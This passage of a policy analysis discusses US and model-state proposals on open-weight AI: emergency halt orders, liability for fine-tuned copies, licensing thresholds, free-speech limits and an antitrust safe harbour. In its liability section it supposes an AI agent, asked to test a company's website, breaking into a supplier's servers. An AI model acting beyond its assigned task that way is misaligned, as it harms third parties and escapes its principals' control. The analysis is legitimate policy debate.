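Almost as soon as it became law, the SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model. This power would be much weaker for open weights. If a company had already published the weights, an order might stop further downloads from its own page, and perhaps hosting by American firms, but not the use of existing copies.

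Most of the bill's other measures would start only after 18 months, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. If AISI's gap of four to seven months holds, people will be able to download models as good at hacking as today's best closed ones about a year before the regular tests begin, even if Congress passes the bill tomorrow.

### Who is liable for a fine-tuned version

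The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. For example, if a company asked an AI agent to test the company's website and the agent broke into a supplier's servers instead, the supplier could claim compensation from the model's developer.

For open-weight models, the rule's scope depends on whose intention counts. If it's the user's, the rule covers accidents like this one but not attacks that a criminal tells the model to carry out. If it's the developer's, the rule could cover nearly every crime someone commits with a downloaded copy. Altered copies are a further difficulty, because a developer can hardly foresee everything a stranger's fine-tuning will do, but a victim may be unable to find the stranger.

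Two model laws from outside Congress differ widely in how they treat open models. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposed a state bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims wouldn't have to prove that the model was defective. According to the summary, "open-weight releases carry responsibility".

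The full text from the Future of Life Institute applies to very large harms, such as injuries to at least 500 people or over $1 billion in property damage. It makes every frontier developer in the "chain of development" jointly liable, and that chain includes training, fine-tuning, modifying and releasing a model. Victims could recover all their damages from one developer, which could then seek the others' shares from them. If a large company published the weights and a bankrupt start-up altered them, the large company would probably pay both shares.

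Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, takes the opposite approach in a draft statute that treats anyone who fine-tunes a model or substantially changes its weights as the developer of the new version. This protects the original developer, but it could leave victims with nobody who can pay. It might also be too lenient on a company that published a dangerous model whose safeguards anyone could remove in an afternoon.

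A sensible rule might fall between these, making the original developer liable for modifications it should have tested for, such as cheap fine-tuning that removes refusals, and the modifier liable for abilities it added. Courts would sometimes find that line hard to draw. But a developer could protect itself by doing a worst-case study before release, which lawmakers should want to encourage.

Ball's draft is also unusual in defining an open-weights release, which includes only the model's parameters, separately from an open-source release, which also includes the code and training data under a recognised open licence. A legislature could use these definitions to treat Olmo 3 differently from DeepSeek's models. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 does this.

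### Whether licensing would end open release

If developers need approval before releasing a model, officials could end open release of frontier models even if no law forbids it. Approval of an open-weight model is permanent in practice, and officials usually get more blame for approving something harmful than for refusing something useful, so many would refuse in doubtful cases. A company that expected this might not apply.

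Businesses are already lobbying against broad restrictions. Slater reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter in summer 2026 asking policymakers to address real risks through targeted measures. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports a similar appeal in December from the Business Software Alliance, which said that open weights lower AI costs across the economy. Many of these companies have an interest in the outcome because they use or sell open models, or the chips that run them, but they may still be right about the benefits.

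How many open models would need a licence depends on the threshold. If the MONITOR Act used 10^26 operations, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act did, gpt-oss, Olmo 3 and every DeepSeek model in the earlier compute estimates could be released without a licence. The fear therefore seems exaggerated for most open developers. If Congress lowered the threshold to cover efficient models like Kimi K3, licensing would affect many more open releases, and the objection would be much stronger.

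The purpose of the law would be to let officials refuse some models above the threshold. The decision is harder when an American model is no more dangerous than a Chinese one people can already download, since refusing it would do little for safety. Congress could tell officials to consider both a model's absolute risk and its marginal risk over models already available, and give them a deadline for deciding.

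The principle behind Slater's argument supports testing a model before release, while the developer still controls the weights, but it doesn't support duties to monitor every user afterwards. He also notes that many harms depend on how people deploy a model, which testing can't fully predict. This is a better argument against holding developers responsible for every harm than against testing.

Licensing may also conflict with free-speech law. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required a censor to act quickly, bear the burden of proof and get a prompt decision from a court. Similar rules for weights would make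 it harder for officials to block a model by never deciding.

### An antitrust safe harbour in return for open weights

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes to encourage open release with a safe harbor from antitrust law, which limits how far competitors can cooperate. The paper calls this "a safe harbor for open weights", a phrase that could be misread as protection from lawsuits over what people do with a model.

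The leading American AI companies have asked Congress for this protection so that they can work together on security threats, including Chinese theft and distillation of their models. Under the proposal, a company that wanted it would have to do something in return:

- Commit to publishing the weights of capable versions of its models on a predictable schedule.
- Have each model pass an independent risk evaluation before publishing it.

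The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that American companies release open weights too irregularly for developers to plan around, so those who want a model they can run themselves often start with Qwen or DeepSeek. It also argues that the main advantage of Chinese models is their price, because any hosting company can offer them and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing.

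That argument makes the licence important. If a company published its weights but required the largest hosts to sign a separate agreement, as Meta does with Muse Spark Open, there would be less competition to bring prices down. Unless Congress required a licence that lets anyone host the model, companies could get the antitrust protection for releases that provided little of the proposal's intended benefit.

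The proposal handles misuse better than the EU's exemption does, because a model has to pass an evaluation before its release counts. But if a model failed, the company would have to miss a scheduled release, so the company and customers waiting for the weights might press the evaluators to be lenient. Releasing older models would ease this pressure. A year-old closed model probably adds little cybersecurity risk, because downloadable models have been catching up quickly, though there is less evidence about biology.

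Safety researchers could study the internals of models that they can now reach only through an interface. They could also plan their work around the schedule and use an older closed model to test whether findings from Olmo hold for a stronger model. They might not get the training data, since the proposal covers only weights.

The drawback of offering AI companies an antitrust exemption in exchange for open weights is that the largest ones could cooperate more closely. Sharing information about attacks and stolen models would be useful, but a loosely written exemption might also let them agree on prices or on how slowly to release new models. Congress could limit the exemption to security work. It could also grant the exemption without requiring open weights, if it thought the cooperation was valuable enough by itself.
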